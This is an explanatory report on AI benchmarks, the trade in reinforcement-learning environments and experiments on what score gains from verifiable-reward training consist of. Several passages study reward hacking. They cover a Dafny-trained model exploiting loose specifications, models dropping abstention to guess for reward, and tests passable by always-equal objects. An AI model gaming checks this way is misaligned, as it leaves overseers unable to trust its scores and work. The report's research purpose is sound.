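In Harbor's *Motivation*, the creators of Terminal-Bench, the benchmark of command-line tasks, write that they were surprised to see people use it for reinforcement learning and to generate examples for fine-tuning. They responded by building Harbor, a software framework for evaluating and improving agents. According to its package page, users can also build their own benchmarks with Harbor and generate attempts for reinforcement learning. Outside evaluators use Harbor too. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, describes using it to test models on a harder successor to SWE-bench.

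The startup Prime Intellect runs a public hub where developers share environments. It calls the hub a "Hugging Face for RL environments", after the popular site for sharing models, according to Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025). Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* presents it as a selling point that an environment built for evaluation can also be used for reinforcement learning. Another startup, Reific, publishes a leaderboard for its environments and also offers them as training material. It reports that training on them raised an open model's success rate on unseen tasks from 25.6% to 39.5%, according to TrustList's *Reific* (2026). A customer could buy Reific's environments for training and then cite its leaderboard as evidence of progress.

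Meta released *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) in May 2026, and its designers foresaw that the benchmark could also be used for training. In each task, a model gets a compiled program that it can run but not read, along with the documentation, and has to write new source code that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite. An AI agent wrote the tests, a median of 770 per program, by running each original program on many inputs and recording the results. None of the nine models in the paper fully rebuilt any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs.

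The method works on any project that compiles into a runnable program, so it is easy to extend. The paper says the same pipeline "can also generate training data", as researchers had already done with earlier benchmarks' methods.

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* is a set of 50 held-out tasks in the same format. Five leading models explore each program in up to 15 separate runs to make the tests, and the pipeline removes redundant ones. AI agents look for and repair faults, while people handle ambiguous cases and make the final decisions. Vetto recommends the format for RLVR because hundreds of small checks give "dense, behavior-driven reward". A half-working program earns more than a useless one, so these checks would provide the continuous reward that Wei found missing from most benchmarks.

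Yang and colleagues are more cautious about partial scores and use them only to compare models. They warn that the share of tests passed doesn't reliably track how much of a program works, and that one failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw. Removing duplicate tests helps, because a model would otherwise be rewarded ten times for one behaviour covered by ten tests. But a model trained on partial scores could still earn most of the reward for an unusable program.

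### The trade in environments

AI companies now buy many of their environments. For a newsletter of the research organization Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and at large and small AI developers. They list three uses for an environment: reinforcement learning, benchmarking, and producing good attempts for a model to imitate. One startup employee estimated that requests for reinforcement learning outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one.

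Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments by January 2026, most of them with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Data-labelling firms such as Surge and Mercor now sell environments too. AI companies also build their own, which avoids paying a vendor's margin and keeps their training priorities secret. Kourabi and Patel report that Anthropic works with more than a dozen vendors, while OpenAI buys from fewer but spends more on data overall.

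Many of the products are copies of commercial software. A seller might clone a spreadsheet program, ask for a table of revenue by region, and have a grader compare the result with a stored solution. Prices vary widely:

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
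| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

A purchased task therefore costs thousands of times as much as one of SWE-smith's inserted bugs. Developers will pay this partly because training on a task is also expensive. Mechanize, an environment startup, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training, so a cheap but faulty task can waste more money than it saves.

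Estimates of total spending are much less certain. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 article in The Information reporting that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the next year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts Anthropic's annual spending with coding and computer-use vendors in the tens of millions of dollars. Wing invests in the field, so it has no obvious reason to understate the market. The news site ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion in 2025 and $8 billion by 2030, but these figures include payments to human experts.

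Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies. Even 500 copies at $20,000 each would have cost only $10 million. In-house staff and expert contractors could have cost much more, but plans and discussions are poor evidence of what either company spent.

Investors are still funding environment vendors. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million in July 2026 to build environments that "train and test" agents, with money from Wing and from insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). In October, Plato raised $16 million to build simulated jobs, and its backers included Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*).

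The trade began with mathematics and code, and coding environments remain the most in demand. One founder told Barber and Denain that AI companies "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and expected rapid growth in office tasks such as filing expense reports. Buyers apparently consider both what a task is worth and whether they can grade it, which gives some support to both explanations for uneven progress. Kourabi and Patel add that spending on photography, music and design has picked up. Graders for such work often use rubrics, so the trade isn't limited to tasks with a single right answer.

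The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel criticized this approach in an essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. It describes a supply chain of companies that provide environments for training models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. It also quotes Beren Millidge, who attributes benchmark gains partly to billions of dollars spent on experts who write questions and example answers "targeting these precise capabilities". Patel argued that if models could soon learn on the job as people do, there would be no point in training them on each piece of software in advance. He took the spending as a sign that AI companies expected their models to keep generalizing poorly.

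That inference is open to doubt, because what companies buy is at best indirect evidence about transfer. A company might train a model on Excel because millions of customers use it, and because teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it separately. Dwarkesh Patel accepted this for common tools, but replied that most jobs also depend on skills specific to one workplace.

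### Why designers choose work that code can grade

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, June 2026) extends automatic grading to professional work. Experts in 55 fields, including law, finance and manufacturing, submitted projects they had already completed, and engineers turned them into 1,490 tasks with graders. By the paper's count, SWE-bench covers five of these fields.

The designers accept only tasks whose results can be verified. They give "Design an RPG game with monsters" as an example of a task to reject, because nothing in it can be checked objectively. They accept a request to reproduce a specific existing game with a specific tool, because a script can play both versions with the same inputs and compare the maps, characters and events. Many graders first check a basic requirement, such as whether a cutting tool would collide with the workpiece, and score quality only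 if the work passes. The designers send a task back for redesign if the only proposed way to grade it is to ask a model whether the result looks right. In a minority of tasks, such as those with video, a model answers narrow yes-or-no questions and code adds up the answers.

The designers have good practical reasons for this. Sun and colleagues ran nearly 30 combinations of models and agent software on about 150 public tasks, producing more than 4,000 submissions to grade. Paying experts to judge each one would have been very expensive. Automatic grading is also repeatable. *GameEngineBench* (2026), a test of programming in a game engine, regraded all 1,210 submissions and got the same verdict every time. Repeatability means that two models face the same standard, but the verdicts can still be wrong, because a faulty test gives the same wrong answer every time.

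The third reason is distrust of model judges. In a talk published as Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the exam's designers said that such judges agree poorly on subjective questions. When nine model judges checked agents' work for cheating in a ProgramBench experiment, they disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks for the three stronger models. Jain and colleagues found that style or the agent's account of its own reasoning often swayed models trained to judge patches.

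But the same study found that tests often couldn't separate good patches from bad ones. When Jain and colleagues used either method alone to pick the best of several attempts, the success rate levelled off at 42% to 43%. Using both raised it to 51%. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of senior engineering work, also combines them. For 44 of its 60 tasks, a program runs deterministic checks, but a model decides the grade and treats the results only as evidence. The model also runs the code itself and considers whether the agent explained its decisions clearly and reported its work truthfully, which unit tests can't measure.

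Making a task gradable can also change what it measures. For example, copying an existing game takes skill, but it doesn't require deciding what would make a new game fun. According to *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026), scoring often covers only a fraction of what a worker has to produce, such as whether a script runs. Agents' Last Exam covers 55 fields, which makes it less skewed towards programmers' work, but within each field it still favours the parts that a program can check.

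The results are also relevant to whether verifiability or effort drives progress. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 scored roughly 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, but below 25% in education, even though every task had passed the same verifiability test. Sun and colleagues suggest that training covers fields close to coding much more thoroughly than other fields. That would support the effort explanation, but they had no access to the companies' training data, and the education tasks may be harder.

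The designers expect companies to train for the benchmark. In the talk, they described a cycle in which AI companies adopt a benchmark, "curate training data to improve on it" and announce record scores. They share full records of agents' attempts with the companies to help them find weaknesses. When someone asked whether people could train on the benchmark tasks themselves, they said people would, and that replacing the tasks every six months should expose models that had merely overfitted. The designers don't mind saturation, because to them it would mean that agents can do the work. That follows only if performance on the gradable parts of a job predicts performance on the rest.

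The best overall pass rate in the June paper was 24.0%. Claude Opus 5.5 now has the best rate, 38.2%, on the leaderboard at Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* page. The two figures don't show how much of the improvement came from training on similar tasks.

### What the public record leaves out

Nobody outside the leading AI companies knows what share of their training resembles public tests. Barber and Denain describe the market for training environments as largely closed, and Kourabi and Patel say that most vendors supply their environments under exclusive contracts. Even the vendors don't always know whether a customer uses an environment for reinforcement learning or to produce examples for a model to imitate.

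The published numbers are only limited evidence of how much training tasks overlap with benchmarks. DeepSeek's 24,667 tasks show that a major developer trains on GitHub coding problems at scale, but not how closely those tasks match SWE-bench or how much of the total training they took up. The resemblance may also be shrinking. One founder told Barber and Denain that buyers were moving away from simple fail-to-pass tasks towards environments that reproduce an engineer's whole working set-up, including a project tracker and a code editor. To measure the overlap, an outside researcher would need a list of the training tasks and the amount of computing used for each.

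## Training experiments: what a score gain consists of

Outsiders can't see what the leading companies train on, but they can train open models, change one thing at a time and check how much of a score gain remains. Researchers have done this with multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code.

### Giving every model the same preparation

An early experiment of this kind, from before RLVR became common, studied ordinary training on examples. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. They use "training on the test task" to mean choosing training data using knowledge of a test's subject or format, without copying its questions. They consider this legitimate, or at least unavoidable. From late 2023, developers' technical reports began to mention such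 practices, including adding question-and-answer data to pretraining and choosing the data mix by its effect on benchmark scores.

The researchers split the models at November 2023 and fitted this equation to their scores:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here C is pretraining compute, r is the score from random guessing, and c is the point at which models start to beat guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead over older ones with the same pretraining compute.

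They then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data for each benchmark. For MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, they used about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks' training sets. For GSM8K, the school word problems, they used about 600,000 mathematics examples. In a second experiment, they used only older models and fine-tuned one copy of each to see whether this could artificially produce the same lead.

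| Lead, in percentage points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after identical fine-tuning for all | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned copies of older models over the originals | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after further fine-tuning for both groups | 0.6 | 0.6 |

After identical fine-tuning, older models improved a great deal and newer ones only a little, presumably because the newer ones had already had similar training. The newer models' remaining leads were too small to distinguish from zero.

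Memorized test questions could also have produced the original lead, but another experiment makes this unlikely. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, are usually scored by checking which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question. Scored this way, newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice, with all the options listed, newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. They had apparently become better at multiple-choice tests, not more familiar with these questions. In the earlier three-part account of inflation, this is mostly selection, because the scores were correct but people read them as evidence of something broader.

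After fine-tuning, the apparent improvement in how much ability developers got from each unit of computing mostly disappeared, but models trained with more computing still scored higher. Developers were also using more computing, so the result doesn't mean that models had stopped improving.

Moritz Hardt, one of the three researchers, still recommends the same remedy. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he compares a model trained for a test to a weaker student who has crammed for an exam, and proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task data before ranking them. He has since written *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026) with Guanhua Zhang and Dominguez-Olmedo, according to ML Anthology's *Hardt, Moritz*. As of October, he considered benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be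 a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). The remedy is easiest to apply to open models, because evaluators must be able to train a model before testing it.

### When the rewards are random

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) trained models with rewards unrelated to whether their answers were correct. According to the summary in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (Fetanat, 2026), even random rewards raised the mathematics scores of some models in Alibaba's Qwen family, but the effect carried over less well to other model families.

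This is strange because a random reward contains no information about mathematics. If a coin toss decides each reward, right and wrong attempts both have an expected advantage of zero. The improvement must therefore come from something the model could already do.

Training may raise a score by making a model's most common outputs more frequent. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, cite research that found this tendency in GRPO. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem in 40% of attempts and spreads the other 60% over four wrong answers. If training makes its most common answer more frequent, its score on that problem rises towards 100%. A model from another family might give one wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 15%. The same training effect would lower its score towards zero. This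 would explain why an effect that looks like learning in one family fails to appear in another.

A model may favour the right answer because it is good at mathematics or because the problem was in its pretraining data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) traced much of the Qwen effect to this prior exposure. Tu and colleagues tested for exposure by giving models the first 80% of a problem's text and having them complete the rest. The table gives the share of problems for which the model still reached the correct final answer.

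| Model | MATH-500 (older problems) | AIME 2025 (newer problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 58.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 58.2% | 0.0% |
| A small Llama 3 model | 2.8% | 0.0% |

Questions are hard to answer correctly when the end is missing, so a score of nearly 60% suggests that the Qwen models had seen many of these problems before. But AIME problems are much harder than most MATH problems, and Qwen models are better at mathematics than the Llama model. A strong model can sometimes guess how a simple problem ends and then solve it, so some of this gap would exist even without memorization.

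Tu and colleagues ran a control on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Qwen2.5-32B reproduced the missing part of each question exactly 23.1% of the time and the Llama model 19.9%, while the other two Qwen models did no better than Llama. This rules out a general ability to complete questions, but not an ability to complete mathematics questions in particular. New mathematics problems as easy as those in MATH would make a better control.

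Still, the probe and the random-reward results both suggest that when a Qwen model's score on an old mathematics benchmark rises after RLVR, some of the gain may be better recall. This affects many open RLVR experiments, including most of those below, because they start from Qwen models.

### Pass@k and the dispute over new ability

Even without exposure, a higher score can mean that a model solves problems it could not solve before, or that it solves the same problems more often. Researchers try to distinguish these cases with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

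If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them are correct, the standard estimate for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k attempts from the n − c wrong ones) / (ways to choose k attempts from all n)

In the kernS example, two of eight patches passed, so pass@1 is 1 − 6/8 = 25%. Of the 70 possible sets of four patches, 15 contain only failures, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70 ≈ 79%.

Suppose that before training, a model has a 20% chance of solving each of ten problems. Training raises the chance to 90% on six of them and lowers it to zero on the other four.

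| Attempts allowed (k) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 54% |
| 4 | 59% | 60% |
| 16 | 97% | 60% |

Training more than doubled the score on a single attempt, but the trained model can now solve fewer problems. Real results often show this pattern. According to Wen and colleagues, DeepSeekMath was the first to report it, and Yue and colleagues (2025) then found it in a range of open models. The trained model solved more problems when given few attempts, but the untrained model overtook it as the number of attempts, k, grew. Yue and colleagues proposed that the untrained model already contains all the correct lines of reasoning, and that RLVR only makes the model more likely to produce them, while reducing variety.

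Other results are hard to reconcile with this. Tu and colleagues describe ProRL (2025), a much longer training run that limited how far the model could drift from a reference copy and periodically reset that copy. The trained model produced solutions that the researchers could not get by sampling the starting model, and it improved most on problems where the starting model was weak. Another group gave extra reward to correct but improbable attempts and improved multi-attempt scores in theorem proving. Fetanat cites a 2026 study by Li and colleagues in which the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model could itself narrow the range of answers. The loss of variety may therefore come partly from how people have set up RLVR, not from verifiable rewards themselves.

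The argument is also partly about what "new" means. A language model gives almost any sequence of tokens a tiny probability, so sampling cannot prove that a solution was absent before training. If training raises the chance of a correct proof from one in ten million to one in two, calling this "sampling efficiency" is technically accurate but not very helpful. The claim that RLVR adds nothing is strongest where the model before RLVR succeeds within a few dozen attempts, and becomes hard to test where it needs more than a few thousand.

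The untrained model's extra successes are useful only if someone can identify them. A programmer with good unit tests could run the model 16 times and keep a patch that passes, but someone who wants legal advice would get 16 different answers with no way to tell which is right. For work that is hard to grade, reliability on the first attempt is therefore more useful than a high pass@16, though the reliability gained from RLVR may not carry over to such work.

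### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Wen and colleagues object that pass@k gives too much credit to lucky answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. A language model guesses much better than that, so at large k an untrained model may get credit for solving a problem when it only guessed the answer.

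They therefore count an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, and call the result CoT-pass@k, after "chain of thought", the usual name for a model's written reasoning. The formula is the same except that c counts only these attempts. If only one of the two successful attempts in a group of eight had sound reasoning, CoT-pass@4 would be 50%, compared with a pass@4 of 79%.

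They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version that other researchers had trained with RLVR on mathematics problems, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. With ordinary pass@k, they reproduced Yue and colleagues' finding that the base model catches up as k grows. With CoT-pass@k, the RLVR-trained model kept a clear lead at every k on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The AIME 2025 result is the better evidence because its problems were published after the training data for Qwen2.5-32B was collected.

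The trained model's advantage was less apparent on two of the other three benchmarks, MATH-500 and AMC23 (another set of competition problems), because the untrained model solved most problems correctly within a few attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on the third, Minerva, which contains many physics problems and answers in varied forms. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

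There were too many solutions for people to read, so a smaller language model judged the reasoning. It checked each solution several times, and the researchers report results under three rules, which require approval from at least one check, a majority, or all of them. They also reviewed some of the model's judgments on the hardest problems by hand.

The judge's mistakes could make the reported gap too small or too large. If the judge sometimes approves bad reasoning, the untrained model benefits at large k, because it needs only one approval in 1,024 attempts, and the true gap is larger than reported. But Wen and colleagues define correct reasoning as both accurate and complete, so the judge could also penalize the untrained model's style by rejecting short solutions that skip steps. Their hand checks found many cases where the untrained model reached right answers by faulty reasoning, so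 style is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

They also repeated the training themselves and tracked the reasoning throughout. The reasoning improved within the first 20 steps, in line with their proof that GRPO favours correct reasoning under certain conditions. After 180 steps, most answers to the easier training problems were right, but a substantial fraction of those right answers still rested on flawed reasoning. Answers also improved faster than reasoning on harder problems. A grader that checks only the final answer would have missed the flawed reasoning, in training or in a test.

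So RLVR probably does more than make lucky guesses more frequent, at least for this model on competition mathematics. Wen and colleagues tested only one pair of models this way, and a lead at 1,024 attempts doesn't show that the untrained model could never catch up with more attempts.

### Changing the grader after training

In November 2026, Fetanat tested whether the measured gain depends on which grader marks the answers. Fetanat trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using five different graders as rewards, and then had graders of all five kinds mark the same saved answers. For mathematics, three were programs that compared final answers with varying strictness, and the other two were language models acting as judges, with 72 billion and 7 billion parameters.

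On 1,819 problems from MATH-500 and GSM8K, every trained model improved on its starting point by 28 to 33 points at pass@32 under all five graders. The choice of grader changed a model's measured gain by at most 1.1 points. The choice among the five rewards also made little difference to the gain.

This is good evidence that grader error did not create the gain, unless all five graders shared a fault. It is weaker evidence about the other possible sources of the gain. Fetanat kept the training and test problems separate, but Qwen2.5 may already have seen some of them in pretraining, and MATH-500 is the benchmark on which Tu and colleagues found signs of exposure. The starting score was also low, at 61% to 65% with 32 attempts per problem, although nearly three-quarters of the problems were school-level. Something in the set-up, such as a limit on answer length, may have lowered the model's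 score before training, and training may have taught it to cope. The five graders would agree on that kind of gain too, so their agreement doesn't rule it out.

The 421 programming problems were nearly saturated before training, since the untrained model already scored above 95% under both judges. That left fewer than five points to gain, and the measured gains ranged from 0.24 to 1.43 points, or one to six problems. Two models trained identically except for the random seed gained 0.48 and 1.43 points under the weaker judge, but both gained 0.71 under the stronger one. Fetanat concludes that the data don't show whether training improved the model's code.

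Fetanat tried to settle the matter by running the code, but the test program was faulty, which Fetanat discovered only by auditing it after the first analysis. For one benchmark, the program defined the function that checks the code but never called it, and for another, it stored the tests as text but never ran them. Code could also pass by returning an object that compares as equal to anything, and some of the analysis counted passing more than half of the tests as a full pass. These mistakes could only make scores too high. Fetanat discarded the scores, along with three models whose rewards had come from the same test program.

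On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, the stronger judge also overestimated two pretrained models, giving them scores about 5 to 9 points higher than they got when their code was run. Fetanat recommends reporting the untrained model's score under every grader and, when that score is near 100%, adding uncertainty estimates and an independent check.

### Unequal comparisons

Tu and colleagues list ways that comparing a trained model with an untrained one can mislead. They accept that RLVR works in domains with graders, but argue that many published gains are partly due to one or more of three confounds.

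Besides exposure, discussed above, a score gain can come from an unequal number of attempts. Some papers report the trained model's pass@k alongside the untrained model's score on one or only a few attempts. In the ten-problem illustration, the untrained model scored 20% on one attempt and 59% on four, a gain of 39 points without any training.

The last confound is that models stop abstaining. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions and gets 20 right. After training, it answers all 100, still gets 20 of the original 50 right, and guesses five of the other 50 correctly. Its score rises from 20% to 25%, but its wrong answers rise from 30 to 75.

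Tu and colleagues therefore measured accuracy only on factual questions that every model in a group had attempted.

| Models compared | Questions not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → version trained for reasoning with reinforcement learning | 2,492 → 63 | 17.4% → 17.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 480 → 81 | 27.5% → 34.6% |

The Qwen model almost stopped abstaining without becoming more accurate. DeepSeek-R1 became more accurate, and its stated confidence matched its accuracy better than before. RLVR isn't the only cause of the drop in abstention. A version of the Qwen model trained only to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers left just 76 questions unattempted and had an accuracy of 17.5%.

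The researchers also reran published models under matched conditions, with the same grader, similar prompts and the average of 32 single attempts. These are some of the results:

| Model | Test | Published score | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 46.7% | 30.9% |
| STILL-3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 39.3% | 31.5% |
| Polaris-7B-Preview | AIME 2024 | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 51.6% |
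| Polaris-7B-Preview | AMC23 | 89.0% | 93.6% |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | Minerva | 48.0% | 39.3% |

In a check of 14 published scores against reruns, eight published scores were higher than the rerun and six were lower. On AIME 2024, which developers often use for headline claims, six of the seven published scores were higher, and the seven averaged 5 points above their reruns. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Tu and colleagues say that random seeds and sampling settings alone can move a score by 3 to 5 points.

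They conclude that several well-known gains shrink or disappear under matched conditions. The table compares published scores with reruns of the same trained models, so it supports a narrower claim, that published scores are unreliable and, on one popular test, tend to be too high. To measure how much of a gain was real, one would also need to rerun each untrained model and subtract its score from the trained model's.

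Their proposed reporting standard would supply those missing numbers. Anyone who claims a gain from RLVR would have to do the following:

- Give both models the same number of attempts, plot accuracy against that number, and repeat the evaluation with at least three random seeds.
- Report how often each model declines to answer, its accuracy on questions that both attempted, and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. If a language model does the marking, test whether rewording its instructions changes the scores.
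- Screen the test for exposure by matching text and using partial prompts, and include at least one held-out test that shows no sign of it.

The standard would catch many of the problems in this section, though each evaluation would need more computing. It requires a stress test for model judges but not for graders that are ordinary programs, so Fetanat's faulty test program could have met every requirement. It also doesn't require checking whether one model had more practice at the type of task, which accounted for the whole difference between older and newer models in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiment.

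### Two attempts to train on verified code

Programming languages such as Dafny allow stricter grading than unit tests. A Dafny program includes a specification, a formal statement of what the program must guarantee, and a verifier tries to prove that the code meets it for every possible input. Two studies in 2026 used this kind of verifier as a reward and reached very different results.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 618 programming problems translated into Dafny. A program earned 1 if it verified and 0.1 if it only compiled. It earned nothing if the model changed the specification or switched off the verifier. On 265 held-out problems, the average reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Allowing for partial credit, between 53% and 58% of the programs must have verified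 at that peak.

Tan then read the model's answers to five of the held-out problems, which the training software had logged at each checkpoint. One problem involved packing cowbells into boxes, but its specification required only that the result be zero or more, so the model returned 0. In another, about the area of a farm, the specification contained a function that calculated the answer, and the model called it. Neither program solved the intended problem, but the verifier was right to accept both, and neither broke the rules against cheating.

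Tan's held-out problems came from the same source as the training problems and had the same weaknesses, so the tricks worked on both. Five problems are too few to estimate how much of the 0.581 came from the tricks, but the reward clearly couldn't be taken as a measure of programming ability.

Tan next had a language model rate a larger pool of 2,334 Dafny tasks for difficulty and for how faithful and leaky their specifications were, and kept 1,149. Training on these raised the held-out reward from 0.003 to 0.247, but it then fell to 0.097. The tasks were harder as well as cleaner, so the drop from 0.581 doesn't measure the amount of trickery. A larger model that could read the verifier's error messages and try up to four times went from verifying 5.4% of held-out tasks to 31.1%. Most of that improvement was in first attempts. Only three of 320 logged held-out runs succeeded after an initial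 failure.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*. Their largest model was a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.6, which could work with the verifier for up to 20 turns. They used DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, and SWE-Proof, which pairs bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified with formal models of the behaviour that each fix requires. When the model had to write both the code and its proof, training raised its success rate on held-out DafnyBench tasks from 66.1% to 93.5%. On held-out SWE-Proof tasks, training raised it from 56.3% to 100%.

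These figures slightly overstate the method's effect, because the researchers picked the checkpoint that did best on the held-out tasks. But the trained models also improved on three other sets of tasks that were not used in training. Their success rate rose from 67.9% to 92.4% on a set that used Dafny, from 40.7% to 54.4% on one that used SWE-Proof's verifier, and from 17.2% to 36.6% on one whose programming language and verifier were both absent from training.

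The researchers then also trained the model to fix the actual software, and graded its patches with each project's own tests, which the model never saw. The share of held-out issues it resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5%, and the share of complete proofs also rose. In this run, the model had help from a second model that the researchers had trained separately to write proofs. Without it, the share of resolved issues went from 62.4% to 68.8%, with no statistically significant trend.

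Better defences against cheating do not explain the difference between the two studies. Ma and colleagues fixed the list of things to prove before each attempt, and scored any effort to alter the specification or assume the conclusion lower than an honest partial proof. These defences would not have stopped Tan's model, because a program that returns 0 when the specification requires only a non-negative number leaves the specification intact and meets every requirement on the list.

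The quality of the specifications probably mattered more. Tan's filter kept 66% of the tasks it examined from DafnyBench, but only 29% of those from the source of the first experiment. Some of the rejected tasks were merely too easy, and DafnyBench evidently has weak tasks too. Ma and colleagues also started with a much stronger model, which already succeeded on most tasks, while Tan's began near zero, so any trick that worked could raise its score more. Ma and colleagues' result is more convincing because they checked it on other verification tasks and with tests of the repaired software. In Tan's first experiment, the held-out reward was the only evidence until someone read the programs.

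Ma and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes close to separating the effect of verifiability from that of effort. They held effort constant by training the same model on DafnyBench for the same number of steps, and changed only whether the reward was pass-or-fail or gave credit for each part of the proof. The more detailed reward made a large difference when the model had to write code and proof together (93.5%, versus 71.0% with pass-or-fail), but almost none when it only had to supply the proof for existing code (76.7% versus 75.2%).

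## Training experiments: transfer to tasks without a grader

In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner asked in which areas beyond mathematics and coding developers could grade hard problems automatically, and how far gains in graded areas would carry over to other tasks. Toner argued that AI could keep advancing rapidly only if the answer to at least one of these questions was favorable.

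Some tasks with no single right answer are still easy to grade, such as writing a poem that fits a set of constraints. Even so, Toner's best guess was that automatic grading would work for only a small proportion of what people want from AI. But Toner expected enough spillover from training on automatically graded tasks that developers could get excellent results in many other areas with small hand-made datasets, perhaps hundreds or thousands of examples each.

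Developers have since used rubrics and model judges to widen what they can grade. The amount of spillover, or transfer, determines how much harm selection does. In the earlier hypothetical example, gradable work gained 30 points and made up 30% of the work that matters. If the other 70% gains a fraction t of those 30 points, the overstatement from selection is

0.7 × (30 − 30t) = 21 × (1 − t)

The example assumed that t was one-third, which gives 14 points.

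Near transfer is improvement in another gradable subject, such as coding after training on mathematics, while far transfer is improvement in hard-to-grade work, such as writing or giving advice. The formula depends on far transfer, but most experiments measure near transfer.

### From mathematics to other graded tests

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 open reasoning models, then ran a controlled experiment using copies of Qwen3-14B-Base and the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy with RLVR and another to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, leaving out those with wrong answers.

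They measured transfer with an index based on relative gains:

relative gain = (score after − score before) / score before

transferability index = 100 × average relative gain on other tests / average relative gain on mathematics tests

These are some of the scores behind it, in percent:

| Test | Before | After RLVR | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
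| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

On tests that need little reasoning, including the last three in the table, the index was +29.3 for RLVR and −41.2 for imitation. On other reasoning tests, it was +79.6 for RLVR and +68.6 for imitation.

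Transfer from RLVR looks larger in the index than in most of the scores, because a test that starts near 10% can show a very large relative gain. Without ACPBench, the index for other reasoning tests would be about 15, and without CoQA, the index for the remaining tests would be about 5. Scores on those remaining tests rose by 4 points on average, while mathematics scores rose by 26. The index is also unstable when mathematics scores barely improve. A third copy, trained to imitate shorter solutions, gained less than 5 points in mathematics and had an index of +741.5.

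Answer format probably explains some of the extreme scores. Both methods raised the ACPBench score by more than 50 points, to nearly the same level, so the untrained model may have struggled more with the format than with planning. HaluEval consists of yes-or-no questions, so guessing would get about half right. The imitating model scored 2.3%, probably because it often failed to give an answer the grader could parse.

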